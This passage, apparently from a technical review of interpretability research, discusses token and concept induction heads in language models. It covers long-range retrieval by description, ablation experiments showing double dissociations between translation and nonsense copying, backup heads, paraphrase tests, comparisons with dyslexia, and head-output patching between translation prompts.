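Oskin also tested whether models could find a passage that shares no content word with the question. He hid a seven-digit code in a long document, attached it to a named thing, and added three similar codes as decoys. The question either used the thing's name or only described it, as when a question about "the pet" has to find a passage about "the cat". The models attended to the whole document. This table gives the share of codes they retrieved:

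| Question uses | Distance back, in tokens | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 1,000 | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description | 5,000 | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description | 20,000 | – | 17% | 75% |
| Description | 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Name | 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 89% | 94% | 94% |

Most cells are based on about 80 questions, but the 94% for Llama-3.1-8B is based on only 16. The larger Llama model could use descriptions over much longer distances than the smaller one, but it failed every time at 128,000 tokens.

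The models could usually identify what the description referred to, but they often failed to get from the description directly to a distant passage. When Oskin prompted them to name the thing before giving the code, retrieval at the longest distances rose from 11% to 69% in Mistral-7B and from 16% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B. Once a model had written the name, it could match that name in the document.

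Performance declines similarly on a public benchmark, *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025). Its questions share few words with the passages that answer them, because earlier tests let models rely on literal matches. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, reported that Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.7 out of 100 on this benchmark with 8,000 tokens of text, 15.5 with 32,000 and 1.4 with 128,000.

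Results from Ma and colleagues also suggest that distant matching is not purely literal. They identified the 16 heads in the same model that were best at locating answers, and found that as a group these behave like token induction heads. They then used the heads' attention to select short extracts for the model to reread. This scored 34.8 on the benchmark at 8,000 tokens, against 9.0 for a standard keyword search, and 5.5 against 0.3 at 128,000 tokens. Even heads that mainly match tokens seem to detect some similarity in meaning, though at long range this is rarely enough to find the answer.

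These results suggest that matching by meaning works over a few thousand tokens in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and over tens of thousands in a larger one, while matching by word works over much longer distances. All these models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may match over longer distances. The results fit Gema and colleagues' work, since the heads they found helped models answer questions about texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

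Oskin regards his survey of Mistral-7B as consistent with the dual-route model, but he did not test concept induction heads directly. He did not rank heads by concept copying or disable any. In his retrieval task, the model has to find the right place and then copy a string of digits exactly. The failures are therefore in finding a passage by its meaning, and a concept head might still copy the meaning of a distant word if a repeated name or phrase helped it find that word.

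## Disabling each kind of head on word-list tasks

If token and concept induction heads provide separate routes, a model should still be able to translate without its token heads and copy nonsense without its concept heads. Feucht and colleagues tested both predictions by disabling the top heads of each kind while a model completed lists of words.

The experiment also helps show whether the top concept heads copy meaning or only strings of tokens. The concept copying score could not distinguish between the two.

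### Two lists of ten words

Each prompt gives ten numbered words, then a second list with a counterpart for each of the first nine. The model has to supply the tenth. Here is one of the French prompts, with the middle items left out:

French vocab: 1. completement 2. inconstitutionnalité … 9. condensateur 10. saumons

English translation: 1. completely 2. unconstitutionality … 9. capacitor 10.

The correct answer is the first token of "salmon", the English translation of "saumons". The number indicates which French word the model needs to translate. A token induction head at the second "10." can match it to the first "10." and attend to the start of "saumons", but copying that token gives a wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues ensured this by leaving out pairs whose words begin with the same token. "Table", for instance, is spelled the same in French and English, so a token head could translate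 it by copying.

They built prompts of this kind for translation from five languages into English, for synonyms and for antonyms. In two capitalization tasks, the second list repeats English words in all capitals or with only the first letter capitalized. In two copying tasks, the lists are identical. One task uses English words, and the other uses random tokens, so an item might read "ence Camer".

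For each task, the researchers ran 1,024 prompts and counted how often the model's first token was right. They then repeated the test after mean-ablating the top k heads in one ranking at every token position, for increasing values of k. They had selected the concept heads for their effect on second tokens, so the selection method alone would not guarantee that ablating these heads lowers first-token accuracy.

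### Opposite effects in Llama-2-7b

| Task | Example | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from five languages | saumons → salmon | Largely unaffected | Falls quickly |
| Synonyms | begin → start | Largely unaffected | Falls quickly |
| Antonyms | messy → neat | Largely unaffected | Falls quickly |
| Capitalization | coin → COIN or Coin | Stays high | Stays high |
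| English copying | stumble → stumble | Stays high | Stays high |
| Nonsense copying | ence Camer → ence Camer | Falls much faster than the other tasks | Largely unaffected |

The two ablations had opposite effects on translation and nonsense copying, a pattern psychologists call a double dissociation. Feucht and colleagues plot accuracy on each task as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The gap between the two curves is largest after about 80 concept heads, or 8% of the model's heads, are removed.

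Nonsense copying survived the removal of the top concept heads, while translation did not. This means that the effect of removing token heads isn't just a sign that nonsense copying fails first after almost any damage. That would have been a plausible explanation if only token heads had been removed, because a random token starts with a very low probability and the model needs a strong copying signal to choose it.

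English copying survived either ablation, which makes sense if either route can repeat a word like "stumble". If so, English copying should fail when both sets of heads are removed at once. Because Feucht and colleagues report only separate ablations, it is also possible that a familiar word needs so little copying signal that a badly weakened route can still supply it.

### Differences between the models

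In all four models, removing concept heads damaged the semantic tasks (translation, synonyms and antonyms) much more than the others. The rest of the pattern was less uniform:

| Model | How it differs from Llama-2-7b | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | Capitalization seems to depend on both kinds of head | Neither kind supplies the capitalized form directly |
| OLMo-2-7b | Removing concept heads also damages nonsense copying | More heads may do both kinds of copying |
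| Pythia-6.9b | Removing token heads also damages the semantic tasks | The two kinds of head may be partly fused |

Capitalization does not clearly belong to either route. A token head that copies "coin" promotes the lowercase token, which later layers must then capitalize. A concept head copies the word's meaning, and later layers determine the capitalization. Differences between models on this task are therefore unsurprising, and the result for Llama-3-8b is compatible with the dual-route model.

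Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also impairs its copying of nonsense, which is a bigger problem because nonsense has no meaning for a concept head to copy. Feucht and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the concept heads and the token heads, which fits the greater overlap they found among this model's top heads. A researcher could test the explanation by removing only concept heads that rank low for token copying. If the model could still copy nonsense, the shared heads would account for the damage.

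Pythia-6.9b fits the dual-route model least well. When Feucht and colleagues removed its token heads, its performance stayed relatively high on English copying and capitalization but fell on translation, synonyms and antonyms. They say they have no good explanation, but note that Pythia-6.9b had much less training than the other models, so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. Its architecture and training data also differ, and one model isn't enough to tell which difference matters. The evidence for two separable routes is therefore strongest in the Llama models.

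### Words of one token

The rankings might reflect the length of the units more than their meaning, since many of the French words span several tokens, while a nonsense item is one or two arbitrary tokens. To check this, Feucht and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Llama-2-7b with words of exactly one, two or three tokens, using 256 prompts per task.

The separation between translation and verbatim copying was clear for words of two and three tokens. It also appeared for single-token words, but removing concept heads damaged translation less in that case. Word length therefore affects the size of the main result but can't explain it alone.

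Feucht and colleagues suggest that token heads can help translate single-token words. This is plausible because the head attends to a token that is a complete word, and the hidden state there contains the word's meaning as well as its identity. If the head passes on some of that meaning, later layers could use it to find the English word.

The way concept heads were ranked could also explain the weaker effect. The ranking used only multi-token names, so it may miss heads that mainly copy the meanings of single-token words. Removing token and concept heads together would help distinguish between these explanations. If token heads help translate single-token words, accuracy should fall much further than when only concept heads are removed.

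### What first-token accuracy can hide

Plotting accuracy relative to the intact model makes tasks easier to compare, but it can give too much weight to tasks the model rarely gets right, whose curves can move noticeably by chance. Llama-2-7b has low accuracy on synonyms even before any ablation, probably because most words have several synonyms and the test expects a particular one. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points at either 10% or 90% accuracy, which is 9% of the baseline at 10% accuracy but only 1% at 90%.

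Baselines can be much lower than 10%. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model using Pythia's configuration. After five examples, it gave the expected synonym for only 1.2% of 2,880 words. An ablation that halved this accuracy would remove about 17 correct answers, but the relative drop would be the same as a fall from 90% to 45%.

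Accuracy also does not register changes that leave the model's top answer the same. If an ablation lowers the probability of "stumble" from 0.9 to 0.5 (invented numbers), the model still answers correctly, so the flat curves for English copying do not show that the removed heads contributed nothing. In their own ablations, Şahin and colleagues measured the change in the correct token's probability, which would reveal such an effect.

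The word-list format also helps the model, because nine completed items establish the pattern and the place in the list before the model produces anything. In a separate test, Feucht and colleagues gave each model two copies of a list of English words and the start of a third, and let it continue with its top 32 token heads disabled. Llama-3-8b copied all ten words but left out the numbers. Llama-2-7b wrote sentences that used some of the words, including "hospital" and "wizard". OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words and repeated phrases such as "French to English" and "English-French dictionary".

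These are single samples, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of output occurs. But they suggest that a model can score well on the tenth item of an English list and still fail to reproduce the list without that help.

### Ablating every position or only the last

Feucht and colleagues disabled each head at every position, including the positions in the first list. When Şahin and colleagues studied copying in the 1-billion-parameter model, they disabled heads only at the last position to avoid disrupting the previous-token heads, which act much earlier in the prompt.

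In the waxwing example, ablating the previous-token head at every position removes the information that the first "ax" follows "w", so copying fails even though the induction head is intact. A researcher could then mistake it for an induction head. Ablating the previous-token head only at the second "w" preserves the information about the first "ax".

Previous-token heads can be very important to copying. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, ablating two of them brought accuracy close to zero. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes similar ablations in three other models:

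| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Copying accuracy before | After removing them | After removing matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The result is clearest in Pythia 1B, where removing random heads made little difference. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the drop that removing previous-token heads did, which means much of the damage was not specific to those heads. All three models also had very low accuracy before any heads were removed.

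This confusion is unlikely to affect the token and concept rankings, because Feucht and colleagues patched heads only in the second half of the prompt. A previous-token head that makes copying possible does so in the first half, so it should not score highly for that role.

However, ablating concept heads at every position makes the translation result harder to interpret. By the final "10.", the model has processed nine pairs of words. A concept head could have retrieved the meaning of an earlier French word when its English counterpart appeared, which could help the model recognize the task as translation. Without the head, the model might fail because it no longer represents the task clearly, even if it could still retrieve the meaning of "saumons". The model can still copy nonsense after the ablation, but this does not rule out that explanation, since a repeated list is a simpler pattern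 to recognize. Ablating function vector heads also damages the semantic tasks, so a fall in translation accuracy alone does not show that the model has lost the word's meaning.

Ablating heads only at the last position would reduce this problem, but it could miss part of the copying. The prompt ends with the period after "10", and a concept head might bring the word's meaning to "10" before another head moves it to the period. If so, disabling the concept head only at the period would have little effect. Comparing both versions would show how much of the damage happens at the end of the prompt rather than earlier.

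The text used to calculate the average also affects the result. Feucht and colleagues averaged each head's output over ordinary documents, few of which contain numbered lists of words. Replacing a head's output with this average can therefore remove information about the list format as well as the word. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) instead averages outputs over the same kind of text as the test. This preserves the part of a head's output that stays constant across such text, so any damage is more likely to come from losing information specific to one prompt.

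### Backup heads

Ablating a head may have little effect if other heads can perform the same function. Wang measured this redundancy in copying with prompts that each contained a block of 128 random tokens followed by the same block. The metric, copying gain, was how much better the model predicted the second block than the first.

In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, Wang identified the five strongest induction heads from their attention. Mean-ablating them removed 60.8% of the copying gain. Ablating a group of 30 heads that included these five removed 94.7%. Wang found this group from the model's weights alone, by searching for heads whose outputs align unusually well with the directions that other heads read from.

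The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Size of group | Gain removed with the five induction heads | Gain removed with the group, leaving those heads intact | Gain removed with the whole group | Gain removed with equally many heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
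| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

In GPT-2 small, ablating the five heads removes 60.8% of the gain, and separately ablating the other 25 removes 72.9%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two groups' contributions must overlap. The pattern is more extreme in GPT-2 medium, where removing only the five strongest induction heads has little effect, but removing a larger group that includes them eliminates almost all of the gain. Testing those five alone could therefore understate their importance.

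The group contains more than spare induction heads. In GPT-2 small it includes the main previous-token head, and in Pythia-2.8B it makes up 43% of all heads. Some of the damage from removing a whole group therefore comes from disrupting other parts of the copying process. Even so, the results show why ablating only a few top heads can greatly underestimate a route's importance.

Feucht and colleagues reduced this problem by removing progressively more heads. But the number of heads that must be removed before a task fails depends on how many backups there are as well as on how important the top heads are. If translation fails after 20 heads are removed in one model and 60 in another, the second model may simply have more backups. The rankings could also miss some backups, because Feucht and colleagues scored each head by inserting its output from an intact run. A head that becomes active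 only after others fail would contribute little to an intact run, so it would score low.

### Random heads as a control

Removing 80 heads could damage translation regardless of which heads they are, so the usual check is to remove the same number at random. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used this control in three models that had to learn patterns in sequences of artificial tokens. Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

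Randomly chosen control heads can include weaker induction heads, which would make disabling the controls look more damaging than it should. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this by drawing control heads only from outside the top 300 by induction score.

Feucht and colleagues report no random-head control for their word lists, but their two rankings partly serve as one, because they removed the same number of heads from each and saw opposite effects. This comparison works well for nonsense copying, which survived the removal of the top concept heads in the Llama models. Its failure without token heads is therefore unlikely to reflect only the number of heads removed.

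The comparison is weaker for translation, because the top concept heads tend to be in earlier layers than the top token heads. Translation might depend on many heads in those layers, whether or not they copy concepts. A better control would remove heads that are in the same layers but rank low for both kinds of copying.

Wang matched controls by layer in this way. The precaution mattered in GPT-Neo-125M, where removing 32 random heads from the same layers as the group destroyed 97.1% of the copying gain, almost as much as removing the group itself. Only two of those random heads belonged to the group. Wang treats this model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

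Trinley and colleagues did include a random-head control when they applied the two-route idea to pronouns. They ranked heads by activation patching on 50 examples, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero at the last position on 50 new ones. In the concept-copying test, the model had to reuse a person's stated pronoun instead of a more recent one:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change after removing random heads |
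|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

In OLMo-2-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, a few heads were clearly responsible for most of the model's success. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, disabling the heads reduced the number of correct answers by only two out of 50, no more than disabling random heads did. Trinley and colleagues think this model may spread concept copying over more heads. Because each pronoun is a single token, the heads in this table may not be concept induction heads in Feucht's sense.

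Token copying was harder to localize. In OLMo-2-1B, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.44 only after removing 72 token heads, and removing 72 random heads lowered it by 0.22. More than half of the drop may therefore not have been specific to token copying.

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Trinley and colleagues interpret this as competition between the routes, in which token copying sometimes overrides the correct pronoun. The routes could also conflict in word-list translation, where a token head at the second "10." can promote the start of "saumons" when the correct answer is "salmon". But Feucht and colleagues found that removing token heads had little effect on translation, so this conflict probably causes few errors in Llama-2-7b.

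## Copying whole passages without token heads, and the comparison with dyslexia

The word-list scores depend on the first token of a single word, so they show little about how a model with a damaged verbatim route would repeat connected text. To test this, Feucht and colleagues mean-ablated the top 32 token induction heads in their models and had them copy a sentence and a piece of code. If the meaning route can copy a passage by itself, the models should keep the content but lose some of the exact wording.

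### Copying a sentence

The sentence is from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, whose narrator has been rereading his notes on a poet's work. Feucht and colleagues put it in the prompt twice, to encourage copying, and had the model continue from the start of a third copy. With all its heads working, Llama-2-7b repeated the sentence exactly. Without the 32 heads, its version differed in four places:

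| Original | Llama-2-7b without its top 32 token heads | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "reread, not without pleasure, my comments" | "reread my comments" | Drops a phrase |
| "comments to his lines" | "comments on his lines" | Changes a preposition |
| "in many cases have caught myself" | "have caught myself many times" | Moves a phrase and replaces "cases" |
| "a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb" | "from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light" | Reverses two phrases and shortens "my poet's" |

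The vocabulary hardly changed. Of the 25 words in the new version, 23 also occur in the original, including the rare "opalescent". Only "on" and "times" are new.

A concept head could account for "times", because a copied meaning of "cases" might lead later layers to write a near-synonym. Copying meanings less obviously explains why the orb would come before the light. When the signal from the token heads is weaker, the model's general preferences about phrasing have more influence, and "comments on" is more usual English than "comments to". The many remaining token heads could also have copied most of the words, so we can't conclude from this example that the meaning route preserved them.

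OLMo-2-7b changed more of the wording, replacing "reread" with "read" and "again". It also mistakenly had the narrator reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments. Pythia-6.9b strayed further from the original. In its version, the narrator finds his comments "in general, true" and agrees with them, and the borrowed light is missing.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled only 16 heads in Pythia-6.9b and gave it more of the sentence to start from. The model copied everything but put "in many cases" in a different place. Because they changed both conditions together, either change could explain the improvement.

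### Copying code

The code was a short Python loop that fills a list called foo with every second item of another list, bar. Without its top token heads, Llama-3-8b wrote a single line that builds the same list:

`foo = [bar[i] for i in range(len(bar)) if i % 2 == 0]`

This is a list comprehension, a common Python alternative to such a loop. It is the clearest example of preserved meaning in the set because anyone can run both snippets and compare the lists, while whether two sentences mean the same thing is partly a matter of judgment.

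As with the sentence, though, the rewrite keeps most of the original's pieces, including `bar[i]`, `range(len(bar))` and `i % 2 == 0`. The original begins by setting `foo` to an empty pair of brackets, and once a model has put something inside the brackets, a list comprehension is a natural way to finish. One early departure from the original could therefore have produced the whole rewrite.

None of the other three models wrote an equivalent snippet. Llama-2-7b also produced a list comprehension, but it treated `bar` as a list of lists and tested a variable the line never defines. Pythia-6.9b wrote `foo = foo.append(foo)`, which in Python replaces the list with `None`. These outputs still have the same general subject as the original.

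The models did worst on lists of unrelated words, which OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b could not copy at all with 32 token heads disabled. This is surprising if the meaning route can copy text on its own, because every word on the lists was English and had a meaning to copy. Perhaps a concept head can supply a word only once something else has determined which word comes next, as grammar often does in a sentence but not in a list.

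### How to measure paraphrase

These outputs are selected examples generated with default sampling, so another run might give different wording. Feucht and colleagues call k = 32 a "sweet spot" because disabling that many heads produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. They report no score for preserved meaning and no passages copied with random heads disabled. The examples show that paraphrasing can happen, but not how often it does or whether other kinds of damage would also cause it.

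A systematic test would use several hundred passages, preferably written after the model's training, since a model may have memorized parts of a famous novel. For each passage, a researcher would disable the top k token heads, with k rising from 0 to perhaps 128, and have the model write a copy by taking the most likely token at every step. Each copy would get two scores:

- **Exact match:** the share of the original's tokens that the copy reproduces in the right order.
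- **Similarity in meaning:** whether human raters or a separate model judge that the original implies the copy and the copy implies the original.

Checking for implication in both directions would catch OLMo-2-7b's mistake about what the narrator reread, which a measure of shared vocabulary could easily miss. It would also catch Llama-2-7b's omission of "not without pleasure", because the shorter sentence does not imply the longer one. For code, the researcher could run both snippets on the same inputs.

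As k grows, exact match should fall well before similarity in meaning does. At a moderate k, the dual-route model predicts this pattern:

| Heads disabled | Exact match | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | High |
| Top token heads | Low | High |
| Top concept heads | High | High |
| Both | Low | Low |
| Random heads from the same layers | High | High |

Disabling both kinds of head would be especially informative, because if the copies still kept the original's meaning, the top concept heads could not be solely responsible for preserving it in the paraphrases. Feucht and colleagues provide a notebook for generating paraphrases, so much of the code for this test already exists.

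### Two routes for reading aloud

On their project page, Feucht and colleagues describe disabling token heads as "giving the model deep dyslexia". The comparison comes from the dual-route model of reading, which psychologists developed to explain how people read words aloud. Readers can recognize a familiar word as a whole and retrieve its pronunciation (the lexical route), or convert its letters into sounds using the rules of the language (the sublexical route).

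Either route can read "mint". Only the lexical route gives the right pronunciation of "pint", because the usual rules would make it rhyme with "mint". An invented word such as "wint" has no dictionary entry, so it needs the sublexical route. In the comparison with language models, tokens correspond to letters, the verbatim route to the sublexical route, and the meaning route to the lexical route.

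Much of the evidence for the reading model comes from people who lost part of their ability to read after brain damage. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives figures for two of them, known by the initials KT and WB. The patient with deep dyslexia in this table is one whom John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described in 1966:

| Disorder | Example | Closest ablation in a language model |
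|---|---|---|
| Surface dyslexia | KT read all regular words and nonwords correctly, but only 47% of irregular words | Disabling concept heads |
| Phonological dyslexia | WB read 90% of real words, but not even the simplest nonwords | Disabling token heads |
| Deep dyslexia | The patient read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school" | Disabling token heads |

### How closely the models resemble the patients

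The comparison with deep dyslexia works well for nonsense text. People with this disorder can't pronounce nonwords, but they often grasp the meaning of a word they misread. Without its top token heads, Llama-2-7b similarly fails to copy nonsense but can still translate.

The models' errors on meaningful text are less like those of people with dyslexia. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, list a patient's mistakes, such as reading NIGHT as "sleep" and VIEW as "scene". The models mostly dropped or rearranged phrases, and Llama-2-7b's "times" for "cases" is one of the few substitutions. Part of the difference may come from the task, because errors such as "parrot" for CANARY were made reading single words, while the models had the context of a sentence for each word.

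Copying lists of English words is closer to reading single words, and Llama-2-7b's accuracy on this task stayed high without its token heads. Its accuracy would have dropped if it had often written "trip" for "stumble". Here it resembles WB, who read real words well but failed on nonwords, more than it resembles a patient with deep dyslexia.

Deep dyslexia also has symptoms that the comparison leaves out. The patient who read NIGHT as "sleep" also read SCANDAL as "sandals", a confusion based on spelling. Most patients also find concrete words such as "table" easier to read than abstract ones such as "justice". Feucht and colleagues' examples contain no obvious spelling-based errors, and they did not compare concrete words with abstract ones in their ablations.

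Some psychologists argue that people with deep dyslexia have damage to the route through meaning as well as a severely impaired sublexical route. If so, disabling only token heads reproduces just part of the disorder. A closer imitation would also weaken the concept heads. Researchers could then check whether the model starts to replace "canary" with "parrot".

Surface dyslexia is harder to match because copying has no equivalent of irregular words. The sublexical route mispronounces "pint", but the verbatim route is always right when repeating a text. Disabling concept heads therefore leaves English copying intact, while the patient KT misread about half of all irregular words. Translation is a better parallel because copying the start of "saumons" is the wrong way to produce "salmon".

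### Why opposite impairments suggest separate routes

WB's difficulty with nonwords is not enough to establish two routes, because nonwords might just be harder, and damage to a single reading system would then affect them first. KT's case makes this explanation less likely, because KT read nonwords perfectly but had trouble with real words.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 for such a pair of opposite impairments. Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* that Teuber was thinking about sight and touch. If damage to the temporal lobes impairs people's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, the visual task may just be more vulnerable to damage. Finding that damage elsewhere has the opposite effect would be better evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

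The same reasoning applies to ablation. The results rule out a single resource that translation and nonsense copying both rely on, if losing more of it always makes both tasks worse. Llama-2-7b translates better without its top token heads than without its top concept heads, so removing the token heads would have to destroy less of the resource. But it copies nonsense worse without the token heads than without the concept heads, so removing the token heads would also have to destroy more of it, which is a contradiction.

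Weaker patterns do not support this conclusion. If one patient does better than another on both tasks, a single resource can explain the results even when each patient finds a different task easier. Performance on one task might decline steadily with damage, while performance on the other stays high at first and then drops sharply. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact.

The argument is stronger for language models than for patients in two respects. Neuropsychologists have to assume that their patients' minds were organized the same way before injury, and that the damage removed components without adding new ones. Feucht and colleagues applied both ablations to the same model, and its weights did not change, so it could not relearn the task in a new way, but other heads can still compensate within a single run.

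### Double dissociations from damage to one network

Neural network models of reading gave psychologists reasons to doubt the inference that reading uses separate routes. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a single network to produce a word's meaning from its letters, then damaged it. Plaut and Shallice report that the damaged network made errors based on meaning, on spelling, and on both together, as people with deep dyslexia do.

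The network had learned attractors, patterns of activity that it settled into from many similar starting points. After damage, it could settle into the attractor of a word with a related meaning or similar spelling. Damage to one network can therefore produce a mixture of symptoms that seems to require several separate impairments. This result concerned types of error, not opposite impairments on two tasks.

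Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a related network to address opposite impairments directly. Bullinaria describes two patients with such impairments. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. One might naturally infer that the brain processes the two kinds of word separately.

Plaut's network learned to read 40 words, and the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones. Removing connections that carried information forward from the letters mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Removing connections to a group of units that cleaned up the meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words, which relied more on those units because their meanings were richer. Both sets of connections processed both kinds of word, so neither was a separate system for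 one kind.

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, makes a similar point without a network. One person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but this does not mean that people digest the two foods with separate systems. Digestion of the two differs only in small chemical details. Chater adds that two tasks can use exactly the same components and still show opposite impairments if each task has a back-up for a different component.

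Juola and Plunkett raise a statistical objection in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000). They found apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route, and argue that these are the extremes of a bell curve. If researchers damage one system many times at random, in a few cases the damage will happen to impair one task much more than the other. Choosing the most striking case in each direction then makes it look as if there are two systems.

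### How far the objections apply to induction heads

Bullinaria replies that many double dissociations in single networks occurred because the networks were very small. In a small network, one unit can matter so much that it acts as a separate system. As Bullinaria and Chater enlarged their networks and spread the processing over more units, the double dissociations turned into single ones, with irregular items failing before regular ones.

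Bullinaria considers Plaut's result genuine but thinks the dispute is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, whether or not we call them modules. Bullinaria also produced a double dissociation in a larger network without separate parts. This required making irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones and carefully choosing the type and amount of damage.

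Feucht and colleagues' result does not depend on such a careful choice, because the two ablations had different effects over a range of k. Juola and Plunkett's objection also has little force here. Feucht and colleagues ranked the heads on one task and then tested them on others, rather than disabling heads at random and looking for striking cases, so chance extremes are an unlikely explanation.

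Chater's digestion example is largely compatible with the dual-route model, which does not require two entirely separate systems. Both routes use the same tokenizer and feed-forward networks, and most of the same attention heads. Feucht and colleagues claim that the routes use different heads for one step, bringing information from an earlier word to the current position. These heads could be a small part of a shared system, like the chemical details that distinguish prawns from peanuts.

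A more serious concern is that back-ups could make the heads look more specialized than they are. Even if both kinds of head normally contributed to both tasks, the ablations would still have opposite effects if nonsense copying had a back-up for the concept heads and translation had one for the token heads.

Token and concept heads might all copy a mixture of spelling and meaning, in different proportions. Plaut's network is the closest parallel to this possibility. If the heads do work this way, copying nonsense would rely more on token heads and translation more on concept heads, with no clear boundary between the two groups. This would fit the heads that seem to do both kinds of copying, and it would fit Pythia-6.9b, whose translation gets worse when token heads are removed.

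Davies's view of double dissociation is a reasonable way to weigh these alternatives. On this view, a double dissociation gives researchers grounds to prefer the best available explanation but does not prove it. The idea that the two groups of heads have different main roles explains the results for the Llama models well, and it also explains why the groups attend to different parts of a word. The ablations do not show that either group carries only spelling or only meaning. To test that, researchers have to examine what the heads' outputs contain.

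## Swapping head outputs between translation prompts

The ablations leave open whether concept heads supply a word's meaning or help the model represent the task. To find out, Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of the top concept heads while the model translated "niño" ("child") from Spanish to Italian. They then inserted these outputs while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese, and it wrote 孩子, the Chinese word for "child".

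That word in Chinese is not the correct answer to either prompt. If the heads had carried the tokens of "niño" or the Italian answer, "bambino", the model should have written Spanish or Italian. They must have carried something about children that later layers could express in Chinese.

### What a whole hidden state carries

The experiment refines an earlier one by Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama-2-7b prompts with five example translations and a new word, in this form:

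Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "

They copied the entire hidden state at the last position of one prompt into the last position of another. For example, the source prompt might translate "book" from German to Italian, and the prompt receiving the patch might translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. The result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
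| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

At the last position, the model encodes the output language a few layers before the word. In Llama-3-8b, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, the middle outcome, where patching changes the language but not the word, was weaker, which suggests that these models encode the two at more similar depths. Patching this position never produced "book" in Chinese, because a hidden state that contained the source word also contained the source prompt's output language.

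Dumas and colleagues did get the model to output "book" in Chinese by patching the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upward. This worked when the patch started no later than layer 15. After that layer, the last position in the prompt no longer took information from the word.

This result had two possible explanations. The patched states could hold a concept that the model can express in any language, or they could hold the German word "Buch", which the model translates into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the same concept over prompts with five different input languages. If the states held words, the average would mix five of them and should be harder to translate than one, but averaging raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the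 gain came from combining languages. Five other models showed the same improvement.

The words in these experiments were simple and easy to picture. Dumas and colleagues did not study words specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

### Patching only the concept heads

Instead of the whole hidden state, Feucht and colleagues replaced only what the top k concept heads contribute to it. For each pair of prompts, they did the following:

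1. Choose a source prompt and a base prompt from Dumas and colleagues' data, each with five example pairs and a word to translate. The words differ, and so do the input and output languages.
2. Run the source prompt and record the outputs of the top k concept heads at its last position.
3. Run the base prompt, but insert the recorded outputs at its last position in place of the heads' own.
4. Let the model generate ten tokens, and intervene again at each new token.
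5. Check whether the generated text matches the source word in the base prompt's output language.

The matching rule is lenient. The model's output counts as correct if it contains an accepted translation or is part of one, and the data often list several synonyms. A model that wrote only 子 would get credit for 孩子 ("child"), although 子 also ends the Chinese words for "table" and "chair". This could inflate the success rate, but it should matter less when comparing the result with the model's ordinary translations if the same rule applies to both.

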